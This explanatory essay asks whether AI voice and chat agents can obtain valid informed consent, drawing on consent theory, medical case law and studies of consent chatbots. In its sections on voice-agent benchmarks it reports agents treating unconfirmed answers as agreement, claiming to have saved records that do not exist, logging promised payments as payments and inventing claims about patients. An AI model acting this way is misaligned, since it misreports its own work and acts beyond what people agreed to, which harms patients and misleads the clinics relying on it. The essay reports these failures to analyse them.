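# Can an AI agent obtain valid informed consent from a person?

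## What makes consent valid, and what does an AI agent do when it asks for it?

Informed consent is permission given by a person who adequately understands what they are permitting. The doctrine became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century, and other versions of it now apply to recorded conversations, personal data and purchases. Organisations used to request consent through a doctor, a clerk, a printed form or a web page. Some now use AI agents, which are conversational systems that ask a person for agreement by voice or text and then act on the answer or pass it on. Whether consent given to such a system is valid depends on what consent has to achieve and what the system does with the person's words.

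For example, a dental clinic's AI agent might phone a patient and ask for three permissions: to record the call, to let the agent's supplier train its models on the recording, and to book a filling and charge her card $240. The patient is the consent-giver. The clinic is the principal, which means that the agent asks on its behalf and that it will rely on her answer. The supplier is the vendor, and it has its own interest in the call because it wants the recording.

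### What a yes does

Consent releases other people from duties (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Consent*, 2021), so an act that would otherwise wrong someone becomes permissible. For example, a surgeon who operates on an adult commits a serious wrong if the patient is unwilling, but is providing ordinary treatment if the patient has given valid consent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* analyzes consent as one person agreeing to another's doing a certain thing to them, under a certain description. That description fixes the scope of consent, meaning the acts, recipients and purposes it covers. If the dental patient agrees only to the recording, the clinic may keep the audio, but the vendor may not train on her voice and nobody may use her card. To get permission for all three, the agent needs a yes to each request, or one yes to a question that plainly includes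 them all.

The release works only if the consent is valid. In medical ethics, valid consent is usually taken to require all five elements listed in *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025), a study of British attitudes to AI in surgical consent: the person has the capacity to decide, receives the relevant information, understands it, acts voluntarily and communicates a decision.

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate the decision. A patient who answers the phone an hour after heavy sedation may lack it even if she chats pleasantly and agrees to everything. Disclosure fails if the agent asks to record "for quality purposes" and never mentions the vendor's models. Understanding can fail even when disclosure is perfect, as when a patient hears that her call will help with "model improvement" and thinks the clinic is trying to improve its service. Voluntariness fails if the agent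 threatens to cancel an appointment she already has unless the vendor gets the recording. Subtler influence, such as manipulation, can also invalidate consent. Sometimes the person hasn't made a decision at all, since people say "mm-hm" on the phone to show that they are listening. Silence counts as consent only where a convention gives it that meaning. A patient who holds still while a nurse approaches with a syringe has tacitly agreed to the injection, but there is no such convention for silence after a question about training data.

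Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* takes the stricter view that she must understand what she is authorising, as well as being competent and acting voluntarily. Other writers, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, think a fair explanation and a real opportunity to choose are enough, so a patient who could have followed the explanation but didn't bother can still give valid consent.

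What makes consent valid depends on its purpose. The patient's state of mind matters if consent exists to secure autonomous choice, while the asker's conduct matters more if it exists to prevent deceit and coercion. A good objection to the second view as a complete account is that a doctor who has explained everything honestly and then notices a serious misunderstanding ought to try again, even though nobody has deceived anyone. This objection assumes that the asker can notice the misunderstanding.

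### Two things that go by the name of informed consent

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes two senses of "informed consent" that people often confuse. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) restates the distinction briefly.

One sense is autonomous authorisation. A person gives it if and only if she intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. Merely going along with a proposal is not enough. The other sense is effective consent, which is an approval that satisfies the rules of the relevant institution or legal system, whatever those rules are. A hospital or a regulator needs effective consent because it has to settle quickly and fairly who had permission to do what.

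A yes can be an autonomous authorisation without being an effective consent, and vice versa. Suppose the dental patient is a thoughtful sixteen-year-old who has read about fillings, asks sensible questions and decides to have one. She may have authorised the treatment autonomously, but her consent is ineffective if the rules where she lives require a parent's agreement. Now suppose the patient is forty and unloading the dishwasher while the agent reads out everything the clinic's lawyers wrote. She says yes at each pause, and an hour later she could not tell you that a vendor was involved. The clinic may hold an effective consent to all three requests, but she has not autonomously authorised the training.

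Doctors have long tended to overlook the authorising part of consent. Beauchamp and Faden report a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what informed consent meant to them. Only 26 per cent mentioned the patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and most seemed to think of it as explaining things. The survey is old, but it is easy to write a call script that makes the same mistake.

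Beauchamp and Faden think institutional rules should be judged against the standard of autonomous authorisation. They do not conclude that the rules must always track it, because rules have to be workable and time spent with one patient is time taken from others. An AI agent that can read out a required script on every call, at any hour, looks well suited to collecting effective consent. But a large number of effective consents is weak evidence about how many people understood what they were authorising.

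### How much the asker must tell

Nobody can disclose everything, so the law needs a test for what to disclose. For medical treatment, courts have developed three tests, which differ in whose judgement decides what a patient should be told.

Applied to disclosure, the test from the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) allows a doctor to leave a risk unmentioned if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the omission as proper. The House of Lords adopted that approach, with qualifications, in *Sidaway* (1985), and lower courts struggled with the qualifications for decades.

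American law had already begun to change with *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. A nineteen-year-old clerk with back pain had spinal surgery, fell from his hospital bed the next day and became paralysed from the waist down. His surgeon had not mentioned the risk of paralysis, which he put at about one per cent, because he thought it might frighten patients away from operations they needed. The court doubted that any real professional custom about disclosure existed. More fundamentally, it held that leaving disclosure to custom would give the doctor a decision that belongs to the patient. It required doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's situation, as the doctor knows or should know it, would probably weigh in deciding about the treatment. The court declined to require disclosure of whatever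 the particular patient would think significant, reasoning that doctors cannot read their patients' minds.

The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an appeal from Scotland, expanded doctors' duty to tell patients about risks. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, because the chance of grave injury to the baby was very small and the obstetrician believed that most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he has cerebral palsy.

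The court stopped applying *Bolam* to questions of disclosure. It used a reasonable-person test much like the American one, but added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to it. This addition came from *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case in which a woman already blind in one eye faced a risk of blindness in the other. It largely avoids requiring doctors to read minds, since they are responsible only for what they know or should have noticed. The judges also required doctors to discuss risks in terms the patient can follow. They held that doctors do not fulfil this duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely demanding their signature on a form.

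The three tests differ in how much of the conversation about the filling the clinic could script in advance. Under *Bolam*, the clinic could write the agent's script by finding out what responsible dentists usually mention. *Canterbury* also permits a good deal of scripting, provided that the clinic starts from what patients would want to know. *Montgomery* leaves less room for it. If the patient mentions that she is playing the trumpet in a concert that evening, a numb lip becomes material to her decision, and the agent should depart from its script to discuss it.

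Unlike a printed form, a language model can at least respond to the remark. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* reports that some designers propose adding prompts that ask patients which risks matter to them. Such a system should be compared with human practice, which is not always impressive. The same paper cites a survey of 550 UK surgeons in which 49 per cent completed their consent discussions in ten minutes or less. All three tests belong to the law of medical treatment, however, and other rules govern the recording, the training and the card payment.

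### What happens on the call

*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how most voice agents work as a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser writes down what the caller says, a language model uses the transcript to choose a reply and any action, and a synthetic voice reads the reply aloud. For a consent call, it helps to separate three further jobs: classifying the answer as a yes or a no, writing a log entry, and carrying out whatever the patient has agreed to. Some newer systems process speech directly in one model, but they still have to do all of this work.

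Speech recognition comes first, and an error here affects every later step. In one example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser working with noisy audio turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the system predicted the wrong object and the wrong action. Chiba, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2Agent*, point out that such mistakes can alter the most important details before the agent has begun to reason. In a consent call, a one-word error could turn "I don't mind" into "I do mind", reversing the person's answer to the question about recording.

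Other people's speech is a particular hazard for voice systems. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen of these systems through simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. The systems completed 38.7 per cent of calls in clean audio and 41.4 per cent with street noise, but only 8.6 per cent with a television on in the background. Some mistook the broadcast for the caller's own words. The researchers chose hard tasks and used an AI model as the caller, so these figures don't estimate failure rates in a real clinic. The same confusion can still arise there, because patients do answer the phone with the television on.

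Next, the language model decides what to tell the patient and which software functions to call. It can get the disclosure wrong. Agents in the billing study sometimes left out a figure the caller had asked for or stated the wrong policy limit. If a dental agent quotes $204 for the filling, the patient has at best agreed to a charge of $204.

The synthetic voice then has to deliver the words. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), an earlier test of voice agents, speech synthesis failed during start-up in 33 calls, before any greeting. A silent call does little harm, because nobody can consent to anything on it. Partial failure is worse, because the patient can still agree. One model that Mishra and colleagues tested wrote mostly in Latin letters in 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations, and a Hindi voice cannot pronounce that text as intended. The transcript of such a call could contain a complete disclosure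 that the patient never heard intelligibly.

When the person answers, the system must classify what they said. The typical error is to assume agreement they haven't given. Mishra and colleagues open with a courier company's agent that tries to reschedule a delivery before the caller has accepted the new date. Pauses make this error more likely, because the software that detects the end of a caller's turn sometimes splits one sentence into two or three messages. If a caller says "Yes, to the recording, but not the other thing," the agent may receive only "Yes" at first and move on before the rest arrives.

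It is worse for an agent to mistake a no for a yes than a yes for a no. The first error wrongs the patient, while the second means the clinic has to make another phone call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, for interventions in the body, a refusal often binds even when the person lacks the information or capacity to give valid consent. An accuracy score that weighs the two errors equally is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is fit to ask for consent.

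The log entry should record what the agent asked and what the patient answered, but it might reduce three answers to a single field marked "consent: yes", or it might not exist. Mishra and colleagues checked twelve suspected rule violations by hand and found that all twelve were genuine. In one, an agent said it had saved a record, but nothing in the system's responses supported this. Twelve cases are too few to estimate a rate, but this one shows that an agent's spoken confirmation does not prove that an entry exists.

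The last step is the action, which the patient can barely check because she hears the agent's reassurance but cannot see what the software did. In the billing study, the simulated caller judged its goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of them (54.2 per cent) had failed the study's checks. Meyer and colleagues had to require explicitly that a promise to pay later not be recorded as a payment. The dental equivalent is an agent that charges a patient's card the same afternoon she says she will pay when she comes in.

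Nothing in this chain tests for capacity or voluntariness unless someone adds a test, and the usual design makes that difficult. In a cascade, the language model receives only text, so slurred speech after sedation may reach it as a fluent yes. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* avoids the difficulty by assuming that a human clinician still assesses capacity, judges whether the decision is voluntary and takes responsibility for the result, but no clinician is on the dental clinic's call.

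## Can an AI agent ask for consent on someone else's behalf?

When the dental patient says yes on the phone, software picks up her answer and the clinic relies on it later, but nobody at the clinic hears her. This leaves a gap if consent has to reach another person before it counts, though it may not if consent happens entirely in the patient's head.

### Does consent need a listener?

Philosophers have debated the nature of consent mostly in the context of sex, but their positions apply to consent generally. Dougherty (2019) sorts these positions into two camps in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*. Defenders of the Mental View think consent is entirely a matter of the person's will. Heidi Hurd identifies it with intending that the other person's act take place, and Larry Alexander with intending to give up one's complaint against the act. Defenders of the Behavioral View think the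 person must do something outwardly, such as speak or nod. Dougherty's version requires public behaviour for all consent, and communication when the stakes are high. David Owens also treats consent as a communicative act.

The mental camp thinks consent differs from a promise. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) agree that a promise does not exist until the promiser communicates it. But they think a person can consent, and so change what others may do, just by having the right attitude, even if nobody finds out about it.

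Suppose a car owner is privately happy for anyone to use the car but has never said so, and a stranger breaks in and takes it for a drive. The case comes from Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent*, which Ichikawa (2022) reviews in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*. Dougherty thinks the stranger acts without consent. Someone who thinks consent is a state of mind can answer that the stranger had permission without knowing it, and behaved badly by not caring whether they had it. Such examples rarely settle the matter because, as Dougherty admits, people's intuitions about them differ.

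*Permissive consent* (2016) describes a "hybrid" account, on which consent is a mental act plus behaviour that signifies it. On another account, consent is a performative, like promising, so saying the words performs the act. Some writers require only that the person try to communicate consent, whether or not anyone receives the message.

On the Mental View, consent doesn't need a listener, so it makes no difference that the listener is software. The agent only supplies evidence of what the patient decided. If a patient says "yes, yes, fine" to get past the agent, without deciding anything about her voice, she has not consented to the training, and the clinic doesn't have her permission even though it recorded her saying yes.

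The communicative view is harder to apply because it depends on whom the patient has to reach. If she must convey her thought to another person, she hasn't communicated until an employee reads the log, and an agent that charges her card within seconds does so before she has consented. This rule would be surprisingly strict, since it would also mean that nobody consents to a charge at a ticket machine. A more plausible version lets her communicate with the clinic through any channel it has set up, as she would by sending it a letter. If trying to communicate is enough, she has met the requirement once she speaks into the phone.

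If Dougherty's distinction between high and low stakes applies to the clinic's requests, consent to the filling might require more than consent to the recording. But Dougherty's high-stakes cases concern sex, and it isn't obvious whether a $240 charge counts as high or low stakes.

On a hybrid view, the patient must decide to consent and also show that she has decided. If consent resembles a promise, it must also be addressed to someone. The clinic is a good candidate, unlike the software, because consent releases someone from a duty, and the clinic has a duty not to drill her tooth or charge her card without permission. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* notes that on many philosophical accounts an AI cannot itself "take" consent, because it cannot bear moral responsibility. The clinic may still be able to receive consent through the AI.

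### Is the agent only a messenger?

A clinic can answer the objection that an AI agent understands nothing by pointing out that a signed form doesn't either. The patient gives her consent to the clinic, and the form records it. This reply seems right for the simplest systems, because an agent that plays one fixed sentence and asks the caller to press 1 does the same job as a form.

A form conveys a clinic's request reliably because the clinic wrote every word the patient signs. An agent built on a language model composes its own sentences. Patients consent to an act as it is described to them, so the description they hear matters more than the one the clinic intended. Suppose the clinic tells the agent to ask whether it may record the call and share the audio with the vendor for training, but the agent shortens this and asks only whether it may record the call "to help us improve". The clinic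 now believes it has permission for the training, but the patient has agreed to something vaguer and probably narrower.

Unlike a consent form, the agent also answers questions. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) propose handing part of surgical consent to a chatbot. They published an illustrative simulated conversation with an imaginary patient, Jane, who is considering tubal ligation, a permanent sterilisation. The chatbot first tells her, without qualification, that the operation will not affect her menstrual cycle. When Jane complains that it had not mentioned changes to her periods, it says that most women notice no change and explains a disputed syndrome that it had earlier only listed among the risks.

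At another point Jane said she had doubts but didn't want to upset her partner. The chatbot told her the decision was hers, mentioned less permanent contraception and suggested seeing a counsellor. This is decent advice, but giving it goes far beyond relaying a message. A surgeon who hadn't read the transcript would not know that Jane had needed or received this advice.

An agent that asks for consent on someone else's behalf decides what counts as a yes. Dougherty discusses a case from Alexander and his co-authors about an unreliable messenger. A host wants a man to come to her pool party and asks a friend to invite him. The friend tells the man that he isn't welcome, and he comes anyway. The case is meant to show that consent can exist without communication. Dougherty replies that the host did express her decision publicly, by instructing the friend, and that a pool party is a low-stakes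 matter. On either account, the messenger's mistake does not cancel the host's permission.

The opposite mistake, reporting consent that the person refused, is more worrying. If the host had said no and the friend had passed on an invitation anyway, the guest would not have permission on any of these views, because the host neither had the attitude nor expressed it. Likewise, if the dental patient refused, a log entry marked "yes" cannot create consent.

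It is harder to say what happens when the patient agrees to the recording and the log shows the recording and the training. In *The Scope of Consent*, as Ichikawa sets it out, Dougherty makes the answer depend on evidence. An act falls within the scope of someone's consent if and only if three conditions hold:

- she has given consent and has not since revoked it;
- the reliable evidence available to the receiver sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant her behaviour to cover that act;
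- the evidence that the receiver would have after making proper enquiries supports this interpretation too.

The log may satisfy the second condition. But if the clinic should have played back the call, and doing so would have revealed the error, the training fails the third condition, and relying on the agent's summary does not excuse the clinic.

Ichikawa thinks this confuses whether someone consented with whether the other person had enough evidence of it. Suppose you ask to use my garden tomorrow to have some friends over, and I nod and say yes just as a train goes past, so you can't make out my words. On Dougherty's principle, my consent doesn't cover having the friends over, because your evidence leaves my meaning open. Ichikawa finds it more natural to say that I did consent and that you have a separate duty to check. If you don't check, you are careless with my rights, but you haven't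 violated them. Ichikawa also argues that the principle demands too much. A foreign-trained doctor working among xenophobic patients would need evidence that each of them accepted foreign-trained doctors, or would be operating without consent.

Ichikawa's account better handles the case where a yes is missed. The dispute makes little difference to what the clinic should do, because on both accounts the clinic should check an unclear answer before acting. It makes more difference to what the patient can complain about afterwards.

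The more an agent phrases, explains and interprets, the more its job resembles that of a junior doctor whom a surgeon sends to get a consent form signed. Having someone else explain and ask is called delegated consent-seeking, and hospitals have long used it.

### The rushed junior doctor

Allen and colleagues describe a practice in which surgical consent has two stages. First, the patient and the surgeon discuss the options and what the patient cares about, and the patient decides in principle to have the operation. A second conversation covers the details and ends with a signature. Surgeons often leave this conversation to junior doctors, who are qualified but still training under supervision.

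Junior doctors are often badly prepared to obtain consent. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90 per cent of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In a study of Irish surgical interns, 57 per cent had never had a senior colleague formally explain the procedure to them, and 73.3 per cent had never taken consent under supervision. The consent conversation commonly takes place on the morning of surgery, sometimes moments before it.

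An AI agent might be better at seeking consent than a junior doctor. Jane could talk to it at home over several weeks and ask the same question four times, and her surgeon could read the full transcript. Allen and colleagues conclude that a language model would probably do better wherever it is acceptable to delegate consent-seeking to a junior doctor. They add that doctors may even be obliged to prefer the model if evidence supports this conclusion.

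They require that the patient be a competent adult acting voluntarily, that a human clinician has recommended the system, and that any concern the system cannot resolve goes back to that clinician. The surgeon receives the transcript and confirms Jane's consent on the day of surgery. They also concede that the evidence is limited. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, includes only five papers on using AI to obtain consent.

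Comparing the AI with a rushed junior doctor instead of an ideal surgeon is fair if a hospital is choosing between the two. But the comparison is a much weaker argument that the consent is valid. Allen and colleagues themselves say that the failings of current practice compromise the validity of patients' consent, so an AI that fails less often may still sometimes fail to obtain valid consent. Hospitals could also train their junior doctors and give them more time.

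### Responsibility, trust and clicking through

A junior doctor who is out of their depth is supposed to notice and get help. Allen and colleagues grant that a language model could not assess its own abilities, or bear responsibility for what it says, in the way a human delegate can. They argue that the treating doctor remains responsible whether the delegate is a person or a model, and should review what the system told the patient. They would also hold software developers partly liable when a flaw in the system harms someone.

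This tells us whom to blame, but the hospital has still lost a check on mistakes. A junior doctor who might have to answer for a mistake has a reason to prevent it. Without the junior doctor, only the surgeon is left to catch mistakes, and the surgeon delegated the conversation for lack of time. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how long the review would take. Jane's questions over several weeks could produce a long transcript, and a surgeon who reads only an automatic summary is again relying on software to interpret what the patient meant.

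Sassi, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond algorithmic trust*, object that *Consent-GPT* greatly underestimates the interpersonal side of trust. A patient may rely on software to get the facts right without trusting it the way she trusts a person who is looking after her. Allen and colleagues had anticipated part of this worry, noting that when a surgeon delegates the consent conversation, the patient is already talking to someone who won't perform the operation. They add that consistent information may build trust over time and that current models can sound strikingly empathetic. But sounding empathetic does little to answer the objection if patients want someone who cares how the operation goes.

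Still, people can validly consent to things done by people they don't trust. A patient might find her surgeon cold and still authorise the operation with full understanding. Lack of trust becomes a problem for validity when it stops her from speaking. If she won't tell an AI agent what frightens her, the agent can't explain the risks that matter to her, and her surgeon won't learn about her fears from the transcript.

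A more practical worry is that people may agree without reading, a habit they have learned from years of cookie banners and terms of service. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* cites research in which fewer than half of patients read the consent forms they received. Allen and colleagues suggest that simpler answers, attention checks and follow-up questions may easily solve the problem, but they say little is known about whether the habit carries over to conversations with language models.

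It may be hard for an AI agent to ensure that patients understand what they agree to. If a phone agent stops for an answer after each paragraph, the patient can just say "yep" every time. Questions that test understanding would help if a wrong answer made the agent explain again or fetch a human. But they also lengthen the call and reduce the number of patients who consent. The clinic paying for the agent may be counting consents, which would give it a reason to design the conversation badly that a tired junior doctor doesn't have.

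### What the law lets a doctor delegate

In *Shinal v. Toms* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that surgeons cannot delegate this task, even to trained human staff. Megan Shinal had a recurrent, non-malignant tumour near her pituitary gland. She met her neurosurgeon, Steven Toms, for twenty minutes and decided to have surgery, but they had not yet settled on the surgical approach. She later asked his physician assistant about scarring, radiation and the date of the operation, then met the assistant and signed the consent form. During the operation, Toms perforated her carotid artery, which caused a stroke, brain injury and partial blindness.

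Shinal sued, saying that if she had known she could have only part of the tumour removed, she would have chosen that as the safer option. Toms testified that he had discussed both approaches with her. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider information Shinal had received from qualified assistants, and the jury found for Toms.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Wecht wrote for the majority that a doctor may not leave others to provide the information needed for informed consent. Without direct dialogue, he reasoned, the doctor cannot be confident that the patient understands the risks and alternatives. Toms had testified much the same: "I have to hear it, I have to know it." In Wecht's account, consent comes out of a relationship with the doctor the patient has chosen, and calls for a "back-and-forth, face-to-face exchange".

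The court ruled only that the jury instruction was wrong, and it left the facts to another jury. Allen and colleagues overstate the decision when they say the court found that Toms had failed to obtain valid consent. They are right, however, that a court that rejects a physician assistant in this role is unlikely to accept a chatbot.

The vote was four to three. Justice Baer warned in dissent of a "far-reaching, negative impact" on medical practice, as Robeznieks reports in *Informed-consent ruling may have “far-reaching, negative impact”*. Four years later, after lobbying by the Pennsylvania Medical Society (2021), the state legislature ended the rule by amending its *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2021) to let physicians delegate the task of obtaining informed consent.

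Pennsylvania's medical consent law lets physicians delegate the task of obtaining consent only to a "qualified practitioner", which means another physician (including one in training), a physician assistant, a nurse practitioner, a midwife or one of certain registered nurses. The practitioner must know the patient's condition and the procedure, and must work with the physician or under the physician's supervision or direction. If the patient asks for the physician, the physician must obtain the consent personally. Everyone on the list is a person with a professional licence or a place in a training programme, so a surgeon who left the whole task to an AI agent would not satisfy the law. The surgeon could presumably still use one to help explain the operation, as surgeons already use leaflets. The law covers surgery, transfusions, chemotherapy and a few other procedures, not permission to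 record a phone call.

UK guidance has been more permissive about delegation. The General Medical Council (GMC) regulates doctors in the UK, and its *Decision making and consent* allows them to delegate part of the consent process, such as sharing detailed information about an intervention. Doctors should first consider how complex and uncertain the matter is, whether anything about the patient's condition is unusual, and whether the patient already trusts the doctor or the person who would take over. The doctor remains responsible for making sure that, before treatment begins, the patient has had the necessary information, time and support, and has consented.

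The GMC wrote these rules with people in mind. The delegate must have suitable training, know enough about the procedure and its alternatives, and be able to hold a proper dialogue with the patient. Software might meet a version of these requirements. But the delegate must also feel competent to do the task, and must understand and agree that they will refer back to the doctor for help when necessary. A hospital can program an agent to pass hard questions on, but this does not make the agent feel competent or agree to anything. The GMC probably included these requirements because it relies on delegates to be conscientious about their own limits, and nobody has yet shown what could replace that in software.

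Under the GMC's guidance *Delegation and referral*, doctors are accountable for their decision to delegate and for the instructions they give. If that rule extends to software, a surgeon who uses an AI agent to seek consent should be ready to defend both the choice of system and the instructions it was given.

### How people in the UK judged it

*Is Consent-GPT valid?*, published in October 2025, tested public attitudes to delegating the task of seeking consent. The researchers analysed answers from 376 people in the UK, who read about Robin, a patient needing keyhole surgery to remove a gallbladder. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the treating surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI app called Consent-GPT explained the operation and answered Robin's questions. All three versions used the same transcript of the conversation, written by GPT-4.

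Participants rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The researchers calculated a validity score by averaging the ratings for whether Robin's consent was meaningful, sufficient and proper. Participants also said whether they would be satisfied with the process in Robin's place, and whether Robin would be justified in suing the hospital over a complication.

| | Surgeon | Junior doctor | Consent-GPT |
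|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agreed that the consent was valid | 86% | 89% | 63% |
| Somewhat agreed that it was valid | 11% | 8% | 25% |
| Strongly agreed that they would be satisfied | 89% | 82% | 45% |
| Somewhat agreed that they would be satisfied | 8% | 11% | 14% |
| Median support for suing, if Robin had heard about the risk | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Median support for suing, if Robin had not | 75 | 71 | 81 |

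Most participants accepted the consent given to the AI as valid, though less firmly than they accepted consent given to a doctor. Far fewer said they would be satisfied with it, and about 36 per cent said they wouldn't be. So people can dislike a way of asking for consent and still think the consent is valid. Participants also trusted doctors much more than specialised medical AI to give accurate advice, rating doctors 8.36 and the AI 4.12 on a ten-point scale.

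Leaving out the risk raised median support for a lawsuit by more than 60 points in every version, while replacing a doctor with the AI raised it by at most about 10. The omission had much the same effect whether the AI or a doctor made it, so participants seem to have held them to a similar standard. One participant wrote that the AI "probably explained it more clearly than a real doctor would". Participants who thought a surgeon was speaking gave the same chatbot-written words nearly perfect scores.

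The AI's lower scores can't confidently be attributed to the AI label alone, because the scenarios differed in other ways too. The doctors spoke to Robin in person for ten minutes on the morning of the operation, whereas Robin could use the app online at any time in the two weeks before it. The extra time ought to have helped the AI, so the penalty for being an AI could be larger than the difference in scores. But some participants may have been objecting to an online conversation, and might have marked down a surgeon on a video call as well. One remarked that a live doctor could have read Robin's body language.

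In every version the surgeon also checked the consent form before operating, so the 63 per cent who strongly agreed were endorsing an AI whose consent form a surgeon also checked. No participant judged an AI agent that asked for consent and then acted on the answer without a clinician, as the dental clinic's agent does.

Participants were also judging a fictional patient, in a survey that took a median of eight minutes. People are often wrong about how they would feel in a real medical decision. None of the participants was over 60, although many surgical patients are. The public's idea of valid consent also differs from that of lawyers and ethicists. The researchers cite earlier work in which laypeople cared more about whether someone was capable of making an autonomous decision than about whether the decision was well informed. A high score may mean little more than that participants saw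 Robin as a competent adult who had signed the form.

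## Can an AI agent tell whether a person understands and is able to decide?

Robin was fictional, so nobody could test what Robin had understood. An agent on a real call has to find out whether the person has understood the explanation, and it should notice if she is unable to decide. Researchers have run many trials of chatbots that explain consent material, but several recent ones measured satisfaction, anxiety or time saved and did not test what people had understood.

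### What the trials measured

In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well people understood a study after using either a chatbot or an ordinary consent form. They recruited 238 people in the United States for an online survey about social media, and randomly gave half of them the form and the other half a chatbot called Rumi. Rumi went through the form section by section and answered questions, using a mixture of fixed rules and AI. The researchers then asked participants about the study's risks and what they should do in situations such as a data breach. The chatbot group got 61 per cent of these questions right and the form group 46 per cent.

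The chatbot group also spent an average of 7.75 minutes on the task, compared with 1.24 minutes for the form group, so Rumi may have helped mainly by slowing people down. The chatbot group still got about four in ten answers wrong.

Savage, LoTempio and colleagues (2023), in *Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research*, studied a fully scripted chatbot that sought consent for research into undiagnosed genetic conditions. Families chose between the chatbot and a conversation with staff, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The median time was 44 minutes with the chatbot and 76 with staff. Before accepting a yes, the chatbot gave a ten-question quiz. Of the 59 people who took it, 76 per cent passed at the first attempt and another 20 per cent at the second. Seven initially gave a wrong answer about whether they would benefit from taking part; the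 correct answer was "Maybe, but not necessarily". The families who talked to staff did not take the quiz, so the study does not show whether chatbot users understood more or less than they did.

Neither system was a modern language model. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* describes three randomised trials of systems that were:

- In Turkey, Aydin and colleagues (2023) compared patients who put their questions about coronary angiography to GPT-3 with patients who had the usual explanation from a doctor. The GPT-3 group understood the risks significantly better and was about equally satisfied.
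- In Canada, Chung and colleagues (2024) had some men talk to ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation. Clinicians rated these men's understanding at 8.8, against 6.7 for men who had only the consultation, and the consultations were about three minutes shorter.
- In China, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious and more satisfied with what they had been taught.

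Only the Turkish trial gives direct evidence of what patients understood. The Canadian clinicians' impressions are weaker evidence because the clinicians could not be blinded to which patients had used ChatGPT. The Chinese result is ambiguous, since patients may have been calm and satisfied because they understood more or because they heard less about what can go wrong.

*Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact* (Ke, 2026) reports a larger trial with the same problem. The trial randomly assigned 130 surgical patients in Singapore to a standard consultation about anaesthesia, either alone or after a conversation with a language model that drew on the hospital's consent materials. Patients then rated their own understanding of the risks, confidence in the plan and ability to recall and explain the risks. The groups' average ratings differed by at most 0.12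 on a five-point scale, which met the trial's standard for equivalence, and the system saved 19.3 minutes per patient. But nobody asked the patients to explain a risk. The dental patient who thinks "model improvement" means better service at the clinic would also rate her understanding highly.

Other recent trials used outcomes even further from understanding. The ASCO Post reports that a language model used before prostate cancer surgery reduced patients' anxiety and doctors' workload. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* describes a large American trial of a cancer-genetics chatbot, in which the main outcome is how many people take up genetic services and testing. A chatbot could increase uptake either by explaining testing clearly or by making it sound routine.

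In an earlier study without a control group, *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Surgical Consent*, Teasdale, Mills and Costello (2024) asked 86 people to play tonsillectomy patients and talk to ChatGPT. Afterwards, 71 per cent felt adequately informed, but some were concerned that ChatGPT couldn't tell whether they understood.

### What the explanations get wrong

A person who understands an explanation is still misinformed if the explanation is false. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025), doctors at the Charité hospital in Berlin typed hip-replacement patients' questions into ChatGPT and read out the answers. They found invented or misleading content in 15 of 39 answers from the ordinary version, but in only 5 of 52 from a version that drew on a document the hospital had prepared. The study had only twelve patients in each group and used a model from May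 2024, which is now several generations old.

A newer model still hallucinated. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared consent texts that DeepSeek-V4-pro wrote for 70 rheumatology patients in Beijing with those written by the patients' own doctors. Three rheumatologists who didn't know who had written each text gave the AI's texts a median score of 60 and the doctors' texts 50. The AI's texts did better on risks, benefits and alternatives. But 27.1 per cent of them contained hallucinations, typically claims about the patient that the records didn't support, while none of the doctors' texts did. A doctor can catch such a claim in a draft, but on a live call the patient would hear it before a doctor could correct it.

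Omissions are harder for a patient to spot than errors, because nothing sounds wrong. In one study that the systematic review describes, ChatGPT's answers to 139 questions about spinal surgery covered only 48 per cent of the standard consent form's content. Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting research consent*, explain that a model that responds to questions may never mention a fact that the conversation doesn't reach. They suggest putting the model inside a fixed process that presents every required fact at least once and leaves the model to elaborate. The dental clinic could do this by playing a recorded sentence about the vendor before the agent takes questions.

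Simplifying a text can also weaken it. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a Korean study in which a language model made consent forms for liver surgery shorter and easier to read, but reviewers thought the descriptions of risks got worse.

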